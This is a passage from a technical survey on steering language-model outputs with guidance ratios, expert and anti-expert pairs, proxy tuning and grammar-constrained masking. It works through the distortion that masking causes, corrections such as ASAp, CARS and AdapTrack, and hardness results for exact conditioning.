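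*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes proxy tuning, which fine-tunes a small model and adds the resulting change in its logits to a large model's logits. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (Merchant and Levy, 2025) describes divergence decoding, which uses the same arithmetic to suppress knowledge.

| Method | p | p₊ | p₋ |
|---|---|---|---|
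| Classifier-free guidance | Model without the prompt | Same model with the prompt | Model without the prompt |
| DExperts | Base model | Model tuned on wanted text | Model tuned on unwanted text |
| Contrastive decoding | Equal for all permitted tokens | Large model | Small model |
| Proxy tuning | Large untuned model | Small tuned model | Small untuned model |
| Divergence decoding | Large model | Small model tuned on knowledge to keep | Small model tuned on knowledge to remove |

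### A classifier that nobody trained

By Bayes' rule,

p(v | x, c) / p(v | x) = P(c | xv) / P(c | x).

The denominator on the right is the same for every token, so the ratio of the two predictions ranks tokens by how probable they make the condition c. *VPG* (Liao, He and colleagues, 2026) gives this derivation for image and video generators, and it also applies to text because it uses nothing specific to images.

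In the two-token example, let c be the condition that the text ends in a. The first token is a with probability 0.231 and b with probability 0.769 under the exact conditional distribution, compared with 0.6 and 0.4 under the base model. The ratios of conditional to base probability are therefore 0.385 for a and 1.923 for b. Multiplying them by P(c) = 0.26 gives 0.1 and 0.5, the prefix values that FUDGE would have to learn from labelled texts.

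With an expert and an anti-expert, the ratio of a token's probabilities under the two measures how much the token changes the odds of the wanted class against the unwanted one. *Guidance Contrastive Token Credit Assignment for Discrete Policy Optimization* (Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues, 2026) interprets the ratio this way for a model that answers a question once normally and once with an added request for a wrong answer. GeDi converts such odds into a probability, which can't exceed one, while DExperts multiplies by the ratio itself, which has no upper limit. If one token is three times as probable under the wanted class and another is equally probable under both, DExperts at α = 1 favours the first by 3 to 1 and GeDi's basic formula by 1.5 to 1.

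*Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models* (Peysakhovich and Berman, 2026) connects the ratio to reinforcement learning. The mean reward of a token's completions, which controlled decoding uses as its score, is a weighted sum of such ratios, one for each possible outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, the sum reduces to one term.

But Bayes' rule applies here only if the prediction without a prompt is the average of the prompted predictions, weighted by how likely each prompt is given the text so far. This may not hold for a chatbot, which has been trained to expect a prompt. And if c is an instruction, P(c | xv) is the probability that the instruction came before the text, not the probability that the text obeys it. If a model ignores its instructions, its two predictions are nearly equal, so their ratio gives almost no guidance.

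With separate small models, the forecasts also describe the small model's completions rather than the large model's, as in GeDi. Suppose tuning has brought the small model exactly to the target for some text weight φ. The ratio of its tuned to untuned probability for the next token v after prefix x is then V₋(xv)/V₋(x), where V₋ averages φ over the untuned small model's completions. Proxy tuning applies these ratios to a large model, which may complete the same prefix differently. For example, a promising first step in a proof gets a low value if the small model can't complete the proof, even if the large model can. The rule is therefore generally inexact for the large model, even at α = 1.

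### Strengths other than one

At γ = 1, classifier-free guidance samples from the prompted model exactly. For other strengths, Sanchez and colleagues state that finished texts follow

p(y | c)^γ p(y)^(1−γ), after rescaling,

which by Bayes' rule is proportional to p(y) P(c | y)^γ. Their derivation multiplies the token rule over all positions and drops the normaliser at each step as if it were a constant. Park, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Progress by Pieces*, make the same statement about autoregressive image models, just after noting that the corresponding claim is generally incorrect for diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise. *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design* (2026) credits that negative result to Bradley and Nakkiran.

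The claim is generally false for text too. The normaliser at prefix x is

N(x) = Σ p(u | x, c)^γ p(u | x)^(1−γ),

with the sum over all tokens u. Multiplying the steps of the token rule for a text of n tokens gives

q(y) = p(y | c)^γ p(y)^(1−γ) / ( N(x₀) N(x₁) … N(xₙ₋₁) ).

The text-level formula divides every text by the same number, whereas here the divisor is a product of normalisers that depends on the text's prefixes. The two distributions agree only if this product is the same for every text that can occur. This holds at γ = 1 because every N(x) is one.

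We can also say which texts lose out. Write V(x) for P(c | x) and substitute the ratio from Bayes' rule:

N(x) = Σ p(u | x) ( V(xu) / V(x) )^γ.

For γ above one, N(x) is one if the condition does not depend on the next token, and greater than one otherwise. At γ = 2, N(x) equals one plus the variance of V(xu)/V(x). Compared with the text-level formula, the token rule therefore penalises texts that pass through prefixes where the condition depends heavily on the next token.

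The two-token example shows the effect at γ = 2. The token rule weights the first token by 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.006 for a and 0.4 × 0.5² = 0.1 for b, so it starts with a 5.7% of the time. The second token is always a. These are the results for whole texts:

| Text | p(y given c)² / p(y) | N at the first step | N at the second step | Text-level formula | Token rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.888 | 1.568 | 10 | 23.1% | 5.7% |
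| ba | 2.959 | 1.568 | 2 | 76.9% | 94.3% |

The text-level formula gives the same 23.1% as at γ = 1. Each finished text either meets the condition or doesn't, so P(c | y) is 1 or 0, and squaring doesn't change it. The token rule squares the forecasts 0.1 and 0.5, which turns a fivefold difference into a 25-fold one. All texts already ended in "a" at γ = 1, so the extra strength only reduces variety and raises the KL divergence from the base model from 1.35 to 1.46 nats.

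In general, the text-level formula uses the average of P(c | y)^γ over completions, while the token rule uses the γ-th power of the average of P(c | y). The difference can be small if the condition is soft. For example, with the earlier classifier that gives 0.9 to texts ending in a and 0.2 to the others, 42.4% of texts start with a at γ = 1. At γ = 2, this share falls to 29.2% under the text-level formula and 26.6% under the token rule, and about 88% of texts end in a under both.

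The token rule leaves out a factor that depends on the continuations, as does a sampler that raises the model's own probabilities to a power one token at a time. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) notes that token-by-token powering is exact only when this factor is equal for all possible next tokens. For guidance, the missing factor is the sum over continuations of p(rest | xv, c)^γ p(rest | xv)^(1−γ). In the example, it is 10 after a and 2 after b. Multiplying 5.7% and 94.3% by these factors and rescaling restores 23.1% and 76.9%. For realistic texts, these factors are as hard to compute as the prefix value.

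### Cut-offs for implausible tokens

The ratio of two very small probabilities can be very large. Li, Holtzman and colleagues give the example of a prompt about Barack Obama's birth. The large model assigns a probability of 0.1 to "1961", a good continuation, and 3 × 10⁻⁹ to the nonsensical token "NetMessage". The small model assigns "NetMessage" a probability of 8 × 10⁻¹⁴, so its ratio is nearly 40,000, higher than that of any sensible token. The ratio can also be too low for a good token that both models predict easily. After "unic", both models assign a probability of about 0.99 to the token that completes "unicorn", so its ratio is close to one and many bad continuations score higher.

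The remedy, called the plausibility constraint, keeps only tokens whose probability under the large model is at least a tenth of the most probable token's. This removes "NetMessage". It also leaves "unicorn" as the only choice, because when one token's probability is above 10/11, no other token can reach a tenth of it.

Multiplying by p, as the other methods do, makes such accidents rarer but doesn't rule them out. Suppose a nonsensical token had the same probabilities as "NetMessage" with and without a prompt, and a sensible token had 0.1 with the prompt and 0.05 without it. At γ = 2 the nonsensical token's weight is about 0.0001 and the sensible token's is 0.2, but at γ = 3 the weights are 4.2 and 0.4. Liu, Sap and colleagues therefore restrict sampling to the base model's most probable tokens before adding the experts' logits. Peysakhovich and Berman keep the smallest set of tokens that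 together have 95% of the unprompted probability, partly because ratios with small denominators are unstable.

With a cut-off, guidance no longer follows Bayes' rule, because the cut-off gives probability zero to tokens that the conditional distribution allows. In the two-token example, after a first token a, the base model gives b a probability of 0.9. A top-p cut-off of 0.9 on the base model then leaves only b, so every text that starts with a misses the goal. At γ = 1, where guidance would otherwise be exact, 23% of texts fail. At γ = 2 only 5.7% fail, so the higher strength is useful here, although it was pointless without the cut-off. Applying the cut-off to the prompted distribution avoids this problem, because that distribution already gives the required token a probability of one.

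Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) use a cut-off of this second kind with classifier-free guidance. They acknowledge that it departs from the probabilistic interpretation and justify it by its performance, although the gains they measured from the cut-off itself were modest.

### Results with expert pairs

Liu, Sap and colleagues measured toxicity by sampling 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation was 52.0% for unsteered GPT-2 Large, 21.7% for GeDi and 12.8% for DExperts at α = 2. Sampling from the non-toxic expert alone gave 46.4%, so most of the improvement comes from the contrast. These scores came from an automatic toxicity classifier, but human raters also judged DExperts less toxic than each alternative more often than they judged it more toxic.

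Without a separate expert, the base model can take its place, and the rule becomes p^(1+α)/p₋^α. Toxicity was then 19.1%, and the text was less fluent and less varied. Liu, Sap and colleagues think the contrast was less effective. At α = 2 the rule also cubes p, which could have reduced variety too, since cubing p alone is the same as dividing the temperature by three.

In proxy tuning, the large model was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and the two small models were the 7-billion-parameter version before and after chat training.

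| Test | Large, untuned | Small, tuned | Large, proxy-tuned | Large, tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, win rate | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Arithmetic word problems, % correct | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Toxic continuations, % | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Truthful and informative answers, % | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

Proxy tuning closed 88% of the gap between the untuned and the directly tuned large model, averaged over these and a multiple-choice test. That figure somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the small tuned model closes much of the gap by itself. On arithmetic, where the large model's ability should matter more, proxy tuning closed 53% of the gap.

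The combined logits can be rearranged as z₊ + (z − z₋), which is the small tuned model's logits plus the difference between those of a large and a small untuned model. The method therefore improves on the small tuned model only if general pretraining at a larger scale adds something useful. It often didn't for programming. With a 7-billion-parameter code model as the expert, the proxy-tuned 13-billion-parameter model solved 65.7% of problems on one benchmark within ten attempts, while the expert alone solved 68.9%.

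Adding logits requires all the models to share a vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) avoids this by converting each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte. The paper used a pair of one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models to steer Llama 3.1 8B, and the combination consistently did better than either the large base model or the small tuned one.

### Results from strengthening a prompt

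Sanchez and colleagues tested classifier-free guidance on models from 2019 to 2023. At γ = 1.5, LLaMA-7B's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage rose from 73.6% to 81.3%, higher than the much larger PaLM-540B's 77.9%. Scores on most other benchmarks also rose, but scores on Winogrande, a pronoun-resolution test, generally fell.

Writing code showed the cost of a high strength. The table gives the share of 164 problems that a 350-million-parameter model solved in one attempt and in a hundred:

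| γ | One attempt | A hundred attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.0% | 22.0% |
| 1.1 | 11.8% | 20.1% |
| 1.5 | 10.9% | 18.3% |
| 2 | 8.6% | 17.6% |

Even where the first attempt improved, the hundred attempts covered fewer problems. Some problems that the unguided model occasionally solved were never solved with guidance. This fits a token rule that concentrates probability more than the text-level formula would, although any method that reduces variety could have the same effect. (The published figures for two larger models are identical to each other, probably through a copying error, so they add little.)

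People also compared guided and unguided chatbot answers, with the model's default instructions as the negative prompt. At γ = 3, 75% of judgments favoured the guided answer for following the new instructions, with no loss of relevance to the user's question. Relevance began to decline at γ = 4. Guidance needs two predictions per token, which roughly doubles the computation. Sanchez and colleagues found no significant difference between a guided model and an unguided one of twice the size on five of nine benchmarks, and each did better on two of the other four.

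Mu and colleagues ran a more recent test on system prompts, the instructions that a developer gives a chatbot before the user writes anything. The negative prompt was the conversation without the system prompt or, in one benchmark, without its detailed rules. They applied guidance to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and to a version that they had fine-tuned to follow system prompts. These are the percentages of tests passed:

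| Benchmark | Original, γ = 1 | Original, γ = 1.5 | Fine-tuned, γ = 1 | Fine-tuned, γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic prompts | 51.9 | 54.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 |
| Distracting examples | 63.3 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 82.1 |
| Rules under pressure | 62.3 | 63.5 | 85.3 | 85.9 |
| Attacks on a password | 55.4 | 59.8 | 77.8 | 78.8 |
| Precise instructions | 66.6 | 75.5 | 84.0 | 85.1 |

Guidance clearly helped the original model with distracting examples and precise instructions. The other gains are within the margin of error, as are all the changes for the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning alone did better than guidance alone on every benchmark. Guidance may have little to correct in the fine-tuned model because that model already gives the system prompt enough weight.

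Most autoregressive image models use classifier-free guidance, but Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues note that it has not become standard for language models. In *Demystifying Classifier-Free Guidance for Auto-Regressive Image Generation*, Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that guidance helps image models because large areas of nearly uniform colour in training images teach them to repeat the previous token, and guidance counteracts this tendency. This explanation depends on the texture of images, so it gives no reason to expect a similar benefit for text.

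### Removing knowledge of later events

Merchant and Levy use the ratio to make a model behave as if its training had stopped earlier. Testing a forecasting method on past data gives misleadingly good results if the model's training data covers what happened next, and retraining a large model without the later data is usually too expensive. Their method, divergence decoding, instead fine-tunes two small models, one on the knowledge to be removed and the other on knowledge to be kept. One version adds α(z₊ − z₋) to the large model's logits. The other forbids the k tokens whose scores under the "forget" model most exceed their scores under the "retain" model.

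On a standard benchmark for removing news articles from a model's knowledge, the method matched or improved on earlier ones. It worked even when the small models were trigram models, which predict each token from the previous two and take almost no compute to run. In a second test, Gemma 3 27B had memorised a set of company mergers. Steering it with two 4-billion-parameter models significantly reduced how often it named the real target when asked to suggest an acquisition, with almost no loss on a test of general knowledge. In a third test, on airline shares, the method reduced the influence of outdated company reports on the model's choice of stocks.

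These tests cover specific facts and associations. A forecast can also draw on later events through indirect connections, which a small model would have to learn before the ratio could suppress them. The large model's weights still contain the knowledge, so it affects the outputs again as soon as the operator removes the small models.

Running two 4-billion-parameter models beside one of 27 billion adds about 30% to the computation per token. The main weakness Merchant and Levy report is sensitivity to format. If the large model writes a numbered list of companies and the small models predict a ticker symbol after each number, the difference between their predictions at that point may have little to do with what they learned in training. The problem is worse if only one small model shares the large model's format, because the small models' formatting tendencies then don't cancel and the output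 can become unstable.

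## Hard constraints and the distortion caused by masking tokens

A hard constraint is a condition that every output must meet, such as being valid JSON. The usual way to enforce one is with a mask, which sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero and rescales the rest. Masks need no training, and software such as Outlines and XGrammar builds them from a description of the format. However, masked texts usually don't follow the target distribution, and computing the exact correction is infeasible in general.

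### From a grammar to a mask

Developers often describe a simple format with a regular expression, which is a pattern for strings. Software converts the pattern into a finite automaton, a machine that reads a string one character at a time and remembers only which of a fixed set of states it is in. Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco (2026), in *A Formal Approach for Understanding the Behavior of Constrained Language Models*, use the example of decimals from 0 up to 1, written as a zero, a point and some digits. If we require at least one digit, four states are enough:

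| State | Text so far | What may come next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | The point |
| 3 | 0. | Any digit |
| 4 | 0.5, 0.57 and so on | Any digit, or the end of the text |

A model's tokens often contain several characters. The mask allows a token if the automaton can read all its characters from the current state and still reach a valid ending. At the start, the mask therefore allows "0." but not "5". Because the automaton has finitely many states, the software can list the allowed tokens for each one in advance and look them up during generation.

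Let N(x) be the total base probability of the allowed tokens at prefix x. The mask gives each allowed token v the probability

q(v | x) = p(v | x) / N(x),

and gives every other token zero. Suppose the text so far is 0.5, and the base model gives digits a total probability of 0.5, the end token 0.3 and everything else 0.2. Then N(x) is 0.8, and the mask raises the digits to 0.625 and the end token to 0.375. In the general rule, this corresponds to a score of zero for allowed tokens and minus infinity for forbidden ones.

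A finite automaton can't check brackets nested to any depth, because it would have to remember how many are open. Formats with unlimited nesting, such as JSON and most programming languages, need a context-free grammar, a set of rules that can refer to themselves. Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) explain in *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* that a pushdown automaton, a finite automaton with a stack, can handle these grammars. The stack records the open brackets, and the mask allows a closing bracket only if it matches the one on top. This is harder in practice because tokens don't line up with the units of the grammar. For example, "({" can be a single token even though the grammar treats the two brackets separately.

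Computing masks takes little time. Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026) note in *GrammarRL* that finding the allowed tokens takes polynomial time for any context-free grammar, and that for the deterministic grammars typical of programming languages, the total time grows linearly with text length. Preparing the lookup tables can take longer, but *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Park, Zhou and D'Antoni, 2025) presents a method that does this about 18 times faster than earlier ones.

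### What a mask guarantees

If the mask allows a token exactly when some valid completion can follow it, generation never gets stuck, every finished text is valid, and every valid text remains possible.

But the text may never finish. A mask for nested JSON can allow another opening bracket at every step, because the model could still close it later, so generation may reach its length limit with brackets open. In *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write function calls (structured requests to other programs) in at most 128 tokens. With ordinary masking, only about 95% of the JSON outputs met the constraint.

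Their remedy accounts for the number of tokens remaining. Before generation starts, the program works backwards from the last position. With no tokens left, the only safe states are the automaton's accepting states, in which the text is valid as it stands. With one token left, a state is safe if some token leads from it to an accepting state, and so on back to the start. The mask then allows only tokens that lead to a safe state. This is the recursion for the prefix value V with yes-or-no answers instead of probabilities. With this mask, all outputs met the constraint. Generation took 10% longer than without a constraint, compared with 8% for ordinary masking.

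Cut-offs such as top-k can also cause failures. When Iturbide and colleagues restricted GPT-2 to its 200 most probable tokens and then applied the mask for decimals, about 43% of runs reached a point where none of the 200 was allowed. Applying the mask before the cut-off avoids this, because at least one allowed token always remains. Iturbide and colleagues instead backtrack when generation gets stuck, forbid the token that led there, and keep that prohibition in later runs. Every text that could be finished before still can be, but the texts' probabilities change.

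An output that satisfies the grammar can also be wrong. Tuccio and colleagues give the example of a model whose most probable words, such as "great" and "huge", are outside the grammar. The most probable allowed word is "real", which leads to "real disaster" when the right answer was "major success".

### How masking distorts the distribution

In the two-token example, the text must end in *a*. Either first token can still lead to a valid text, so the mask leaves their probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4. At the second step, the mask forbids *b*, so the text always ends in *a*.

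| Text | Base model | Masking | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 6% | 60% | 23.1% |
| ba | 20% | 40% | 76.9% |

The base model makes ba more than three times as probable as aa, but masking makes aa more probable than ba. The masked distribution's KL divergence from the base model is 1.66 nats, compared with the minimum of 1.35 nats, which the target achieves.

Multiplying the masked probabilities along a valid text of n tokens shows the cause:

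q(y) = p(y) / ( N(x₀) N(x₁) … N(xₙ₋₁) ).

The target divides the base model's probability for every valid text by the same number, Z, but masking divides it by a number that depends on the text. This divisor is 1 × 0.1 for aa and 1 × 0.5 for ba. Masking therefore raises the relative probability of texts that pass through prefixes where the base model gives the allowed tokens little probability.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a larger example, adapted from earlier work. The base model writes five binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The grammar allows every string that begins with 1, but only one that begins with 0, which is 00000. The 17 valid strings are equally probable under the base model, so each should have probability 1/17. Under the mask, the first digit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. After a 0, the mask forces four more zeros,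 so 00000 has probability 1/2. The other 16 strings have probability 1/32 each, as in the base model, so 00000 receives all the probability of the 15 invalid strings.

The same effect can produce wrong code. In *AdapTrack*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) asked a model for the function that computes the rank of a matrix in PyTorch 2.0, a machine-learning library. The model assigned a probability of 57% to `matrix_rank`, which that version no longer includes, 19% to the correct `linalg.matrix_rank`, and 0.2% to the unrelated `matrix_power`. Masking invalid names raised the probability of `matrix_power` to 58%. The mask had to allow "matrix" because some valid names begin that way. After "matrix_", it removed "rank", which had 99.6% of the probability at that point, and nearly all of that probability went to "power".

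### The chance of a valid completion

The exact token rule multiplies p(v | x) by the prefix value V(xv). For a hard constraint, V(xv) is the probability that the base model will complete xv validly. A mask replaces this probability with 1 whenever it is above zero. In the binary example, V is 1/16 after a first 0 and 1 after a first 1. Multiplying each by its base probability of 1/2 and rescaling gives the correct first-step probabilities, 1/17 and 16/17.

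*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng et al., 2026) proves that masking is exact at a given step if and only if V is the same for all allowed tokens. This holds when each token is independent of the earlier ones and the constraint forbids the same tokens at every position of a fixed-length text. It generally fails for real language models, even if the constraint only bans one word. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet et al., 2024) uses the example of banning "malaria". A sentence about mosquitoes raising the risk of something often leads to the banned word, so under the target it should become less probable from the start, whereas a mask acts only when the word is about to appear.

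Nie and colleagues also examined speculative decoding, a way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. The procedure preserves the large model's distribution exactly, including any distortion a mask has introduced. They confirmed this in 33 combinations of model and grammar.

Total variation distance measures this distortion as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of texts, on a scale from 0 to 1. With Qwen3-8B, the distance between the masked and target distributions was 0.17 to 0.68 for small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings. For strings of 16 balanced brackets nested at most three deep, it was 0.996. This is an extreme case, because without a mask the model produces such a string only about once in ten million attempts.

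Small values of V also make the correction hard to estimate. If every estimate of V is within δ of its true value, and V̄ is the average of V over tokens drawn from the mask, Nie and colleagues show that the total variation distance from the exact distribution at that step is at most

δ / (V̄ − δ), provided that δ is smaller than V̄.

In the two-token example, V̄ is 0.26. If the estimates are 0.15 after a and 0.45 after b, instead of the true values 0.1 and 0.5, the bound on the distance is 0.24, while the actual distance is 0.10. If V̄ is one in ten million, the bound is useless unless the estimates are accurate to within about one in twenty million.

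### Grammar-aligned decoding and ASAp

*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines the task of sampling texts that always follow the grammar and keep their relative probabilities under the base model. Its algorithm, ASAp (Adaptive Sampling with Approximate Expected Futures), starts as ordinary masking and learns V from its own samples.

ASAp starts by assuming that V is 1 for every prefix the grammar allows, and draws a text using the exact token rule with these estimates. At each prefix of that text, the mask shows which next tokens are invalid and the base model gives their probabilities. ASAp sets V to zero for those tokens, updates its estimates for earlier prefixes with the recursion for V, and draws the next text with the improved estimates. The estimates start too high and can only fall, and with enough samples the distribution converges to the target.

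But the distribution can move further from the correct one before it improves. In the two-token example, if the first sample begins with b, ASAp sets its estimate of V(b) to 0.5 but leaves its estimate of V(a) at 1. The next sample then begins with a 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 75% of the time, which is further from the correct 23.1% than the original 60%. If the first sample begins with a, the estimate of V(a) drops to 0.1 and the next sample begins with a only 13% of the time. The probabilities are correct only after ASAp has visited both prefixes.

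In tests on code generation and structured language tasks, Park, Wang and colleagues found that ASAp's outputs were often more probable under the base model than those produced by masking. However, *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that ASAp can need thousands of samples to start converging. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp works well when a few errors account for most of the invalid probability. It is slow when there are many errors, because it has to discover each one, and the number of possible errors can grow exponentially with the length of the text.

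### Corrections that are exact from the first sample

*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) presents CARS, which keeps ASAp's record of invalid prefixes but samples without a mask. CARS draws a text from the base model with all known invalid prefixes removed, and rejects the text if it breaks the constraint. Either way, it then uses the grammar to find the invalid next tokens at each prefix of the text, and removes those continuations too.

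Suppose the first draw in the two-token example is ab. CARS rejects and removes it. The remaining texts aa, ba and bb have a total probability of 0.46, so the next draw has a 13% chance of beginning with a, as with ASAp. ASAp would force every text that begins with b to end in a, whereas CARS can draw bb and reject it. CARS never removes a valid text, so aa and ba keep their ratio of 0.06 to 0.20, and every accepted text follows the target. The chance of acceptance rises from 26% to 57% after the first draw, and to 100% once CARS has also visited b.

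Parys and colleagues tested CARS with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on writing database queries in SQL and on generating molecules:

| Method | Correct SQL queries | Outputs generated per query | Valid molecules | Outputs generated for 100 molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 52.5% | 1.00 | 70% | 100 |
| Rejection sampling | 57.6% | 2.06 | 85% | 793 |
| CARS | 57.8% | 1.11 | 87% | 183 |

Rejection sampling and CARS are equally accurate, as expected, because they have the same target distribution. The gain of about five points on SQL therefore comes from sampling the right distribution. The molecule results vary more between runs, with standard deviations of 9 to 16 points, so the difference in validity is less certain.

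CARS saves little when invalid texts don't share short prefixes. If a constraint requires a particular token at position 20, each rejected text rules out only one of a vast number of 19-token beginnings. When Qwen models generated SQL test files with the grammar in the prompt, no exact method produced 100 valid files within 2,000 attempts. Parys and colleagues suggest that approximate methods may be more practical in such cases.

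Li, Li and colleagues propose AdapTrack, which backtracks within a text instead of rejecting it. Once "matrix_" turns out to be mostly a dead end, the probability of "matrix" should fall from 60.46% to 0.55%. The program therefore keeps "matrix" with probability 0.55/60.46, or 0.91%, and otherwise returns to that point and chooses a different token. Li, Li and colleagues prove that the result follows the base model's conditional distribution given what the program has found so far about which prefixes are valid. In the two-token example, adding up all the ways the program can backtrack gives aa a probability of exactly 23.1%, even for the first text.

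AdapTrack improved accuracy by up to 361% relative to masking on a synthetic test of completing library function names, which was designed around this kind of failure. The largest improvement was 39% on similar examples from real code, and 6% to 8% on two general programming benchmarks.

### Learning the correction in advance

The SHIM method of Özgü and colleagues instead trains a small model once for each grammar. They draw 1,000 texts from the base model without a mask and label every prefix by whether the finished text was valid, much as FUDGE labels prefixes for its classifier. The model, either logistic regression or a small neural network, predicts validity from the parser's state, its progress through the current word or symbol, and the candidate token. The masking software already tracks the first two. During generation, SHIM adds the logarithm of the prediction for each allowed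 token to that token's logit.

The table gives averages over 14 grammars for logical expressions, with Mistral-7B as the base model:

| Method | KL from the target, in nats | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, limited to 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |

With so few samples, ASAp was further from the target than plain masking. The logistic regression was faster than masking, probably because it avoided choices that force long completions. On four SQL queries, SHIM usually matched or improved on masking, but masking was best on one of them.

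These divergences cover only valid texts that appeared among 1,000 samples from the base model, with both distributions rescaled to that set. They therefore exclude any probability that a method assigns to valid texts the base model rarely writes, such as matrix_power in the PyTorch example. SHIM also applies the same correction to all prefixes with the same features, even if the base model would continue them differently.

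Nie and colleagues tried a simpler estimate that needs no training. It sums the probabilities of the tokens that the grammar would allow one token ahead, using the base model's current predictions in place of its next ones. In one test on bracket strings, the estimate reduced the total variation distance from 0.418 to 0.359, while exact computation reduced it to 0.014. On some JSON formats, the one-step estimate made the distribution worse.

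Another approach is to train the base model to work better with the mask. GrammarRL does this with reinforcement learning and scored 9.8 points higher on average than greedy masked decoding across three tasks. Because it changes the model's weights, it isn't steering in the sense used here.

### Why exact conditioning is hard

A fast and exact algorithm for V would make these corrections unnecessary, but there is strong evidence that no such algorithm exists. Pachet and Roy (2026) prove in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* that computing the normaliser Z exactly is #P-hard, even when the only constraint is that the text has a fixed length. #P is a class of counting problems that includes #SAT, the problem of counting the true/false assignments to a logical formula's variables that make the formula true. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in #P, and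 no polynomial-time algorithm is known for any #P-hard problem.

The proof turns a formula with m variables into an autoregressive model:

1. The model writes m tokens, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. Together they assign a value to every variable.
2. It then checks whether the assignment makes the formula true. If so, it ends the text at position m + 1.
3. If not, it writes a filler token and ends the text at position m + 2.

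Checking a single assignment is fast, so every next-token distribution is easy to compute. Now condition on the end token being at position m + 1. Each assignment has a probability of 2⁻ᵐ, and only those that make the formula true give a text of the right length. Therefore

Z = (number of assignments that make the formula true) / 2ᵐ.

Multiplying Z by 2ᵐ gives the answer to #SAT, so computing Z is at least as hard as #SAT. For example, three of the four possible assignments satisfy the formula "v₁ or v₂", so Z is 3/4.

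A finite automaton can check the length of a text just by counting tokens, so the difficulty comes entirely from the model. The result also covers lines with an exact number of syllables and filling a gap before a given ending, because both include fixed length as a special case. The constraint can also be a source of difficulty, since Nie and colleagues prove that computing V is #P-hard for general context-free grammars even if the model draws each token independently.

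These are worst-case results about exact computation. Trained language models aren't built from logical formulas, and a good approximation may be easy to find. Pachet and Roy conclude that an exact sampler that reweights one token at a time would need these intractable sums. CARS and rejection sampling avoid computing Z, but they can be extremely slow. If only one of 2⁵⁰ assignments works, rejection sampling needs about 10¹⁵ draws on average. An exact sampler that was always fast would find such assignments quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

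### Whether another autoregressive model can match the target

Kim and colleagues prove that one cannot always replace mask correction with a second, efficient autoregressive model whose own distribution is the target. Their theorem assumes P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. Under this assumption, there is a base model and a constraint, both computable in polynomial time, such that no polynomial-time autoregressive model can produce exactly the same set of texts as the target.

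In the proof, the base model writes a logical formula followed by an assignment of values to its variables, and the constraint is that the assignment makes the formula true. Under the target, a formula has positive probability exactly when some assignment makes it true. Suppose a polynomial-time autoregressive model had the same set of possible texts. We could then find out whether a formula has a solution by multiplying the model's next-token probabilities along the formula and checking whether the product is above zero. This would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time, which is impossible if P ≠ NP.

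The informal version of the theorem leaves out the limit on computing time, and without that limit it is false for texts of bounded length. The exact token rule p(v | x)V(xv)/V(x) defines an autoregressive model that matches the target, and a program with unlimited time can compute V by checking every completion. This agrees with the correspondence Blondel and colleagues proved between autoregressive and energy-based models, which shows that the right logits exist. Kim and colleagues' theorem is that a polynomial-time model can't always compute them.

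Kim and colleagues define an autoregressive model's next-token distribution as a softmax of real-valued logits, which is never exactly zero. Under that definition the theorem holds trivially, because an unmasked network can't assign zero probability to any text. The proof from logical formulas is more informative because it also applies to models that can set probabilities to zero with a mask.

The theorem still allows close approximations. Kim and colleagues' method, GUARD, trains a model r to approximate the target σ and discards any invalid texts it writes. If A is the share of texts kept and r′ is their distribution, then

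KL(σ ‖ r) = KL(σ ‖ r′) − log A.

Both terms on the right are non-negative, so training that lowers the left side limits both the remaining distortion and the number of discarded texts. In the two-token example, suppose r begins with a 30% of the time and ends with a 80% of the time, whatever the first token. Then 80% of its texts are kept, and 30% of those are aa. The distortion is 0.01 nats and −log 0.8 is 0.22 nats, for a total of about 0.24.

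### Replacing the base model with a hidden Markov model

The hardness proofs rely on either complex grammars or models that can use the entire prefix. If both the model and the constraint have few states, V is easy to compute. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* by Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) uses this fact in a system called Ctrl-G, which steers the base model with completion probabilities from a simpler model, a hidden Markov model.

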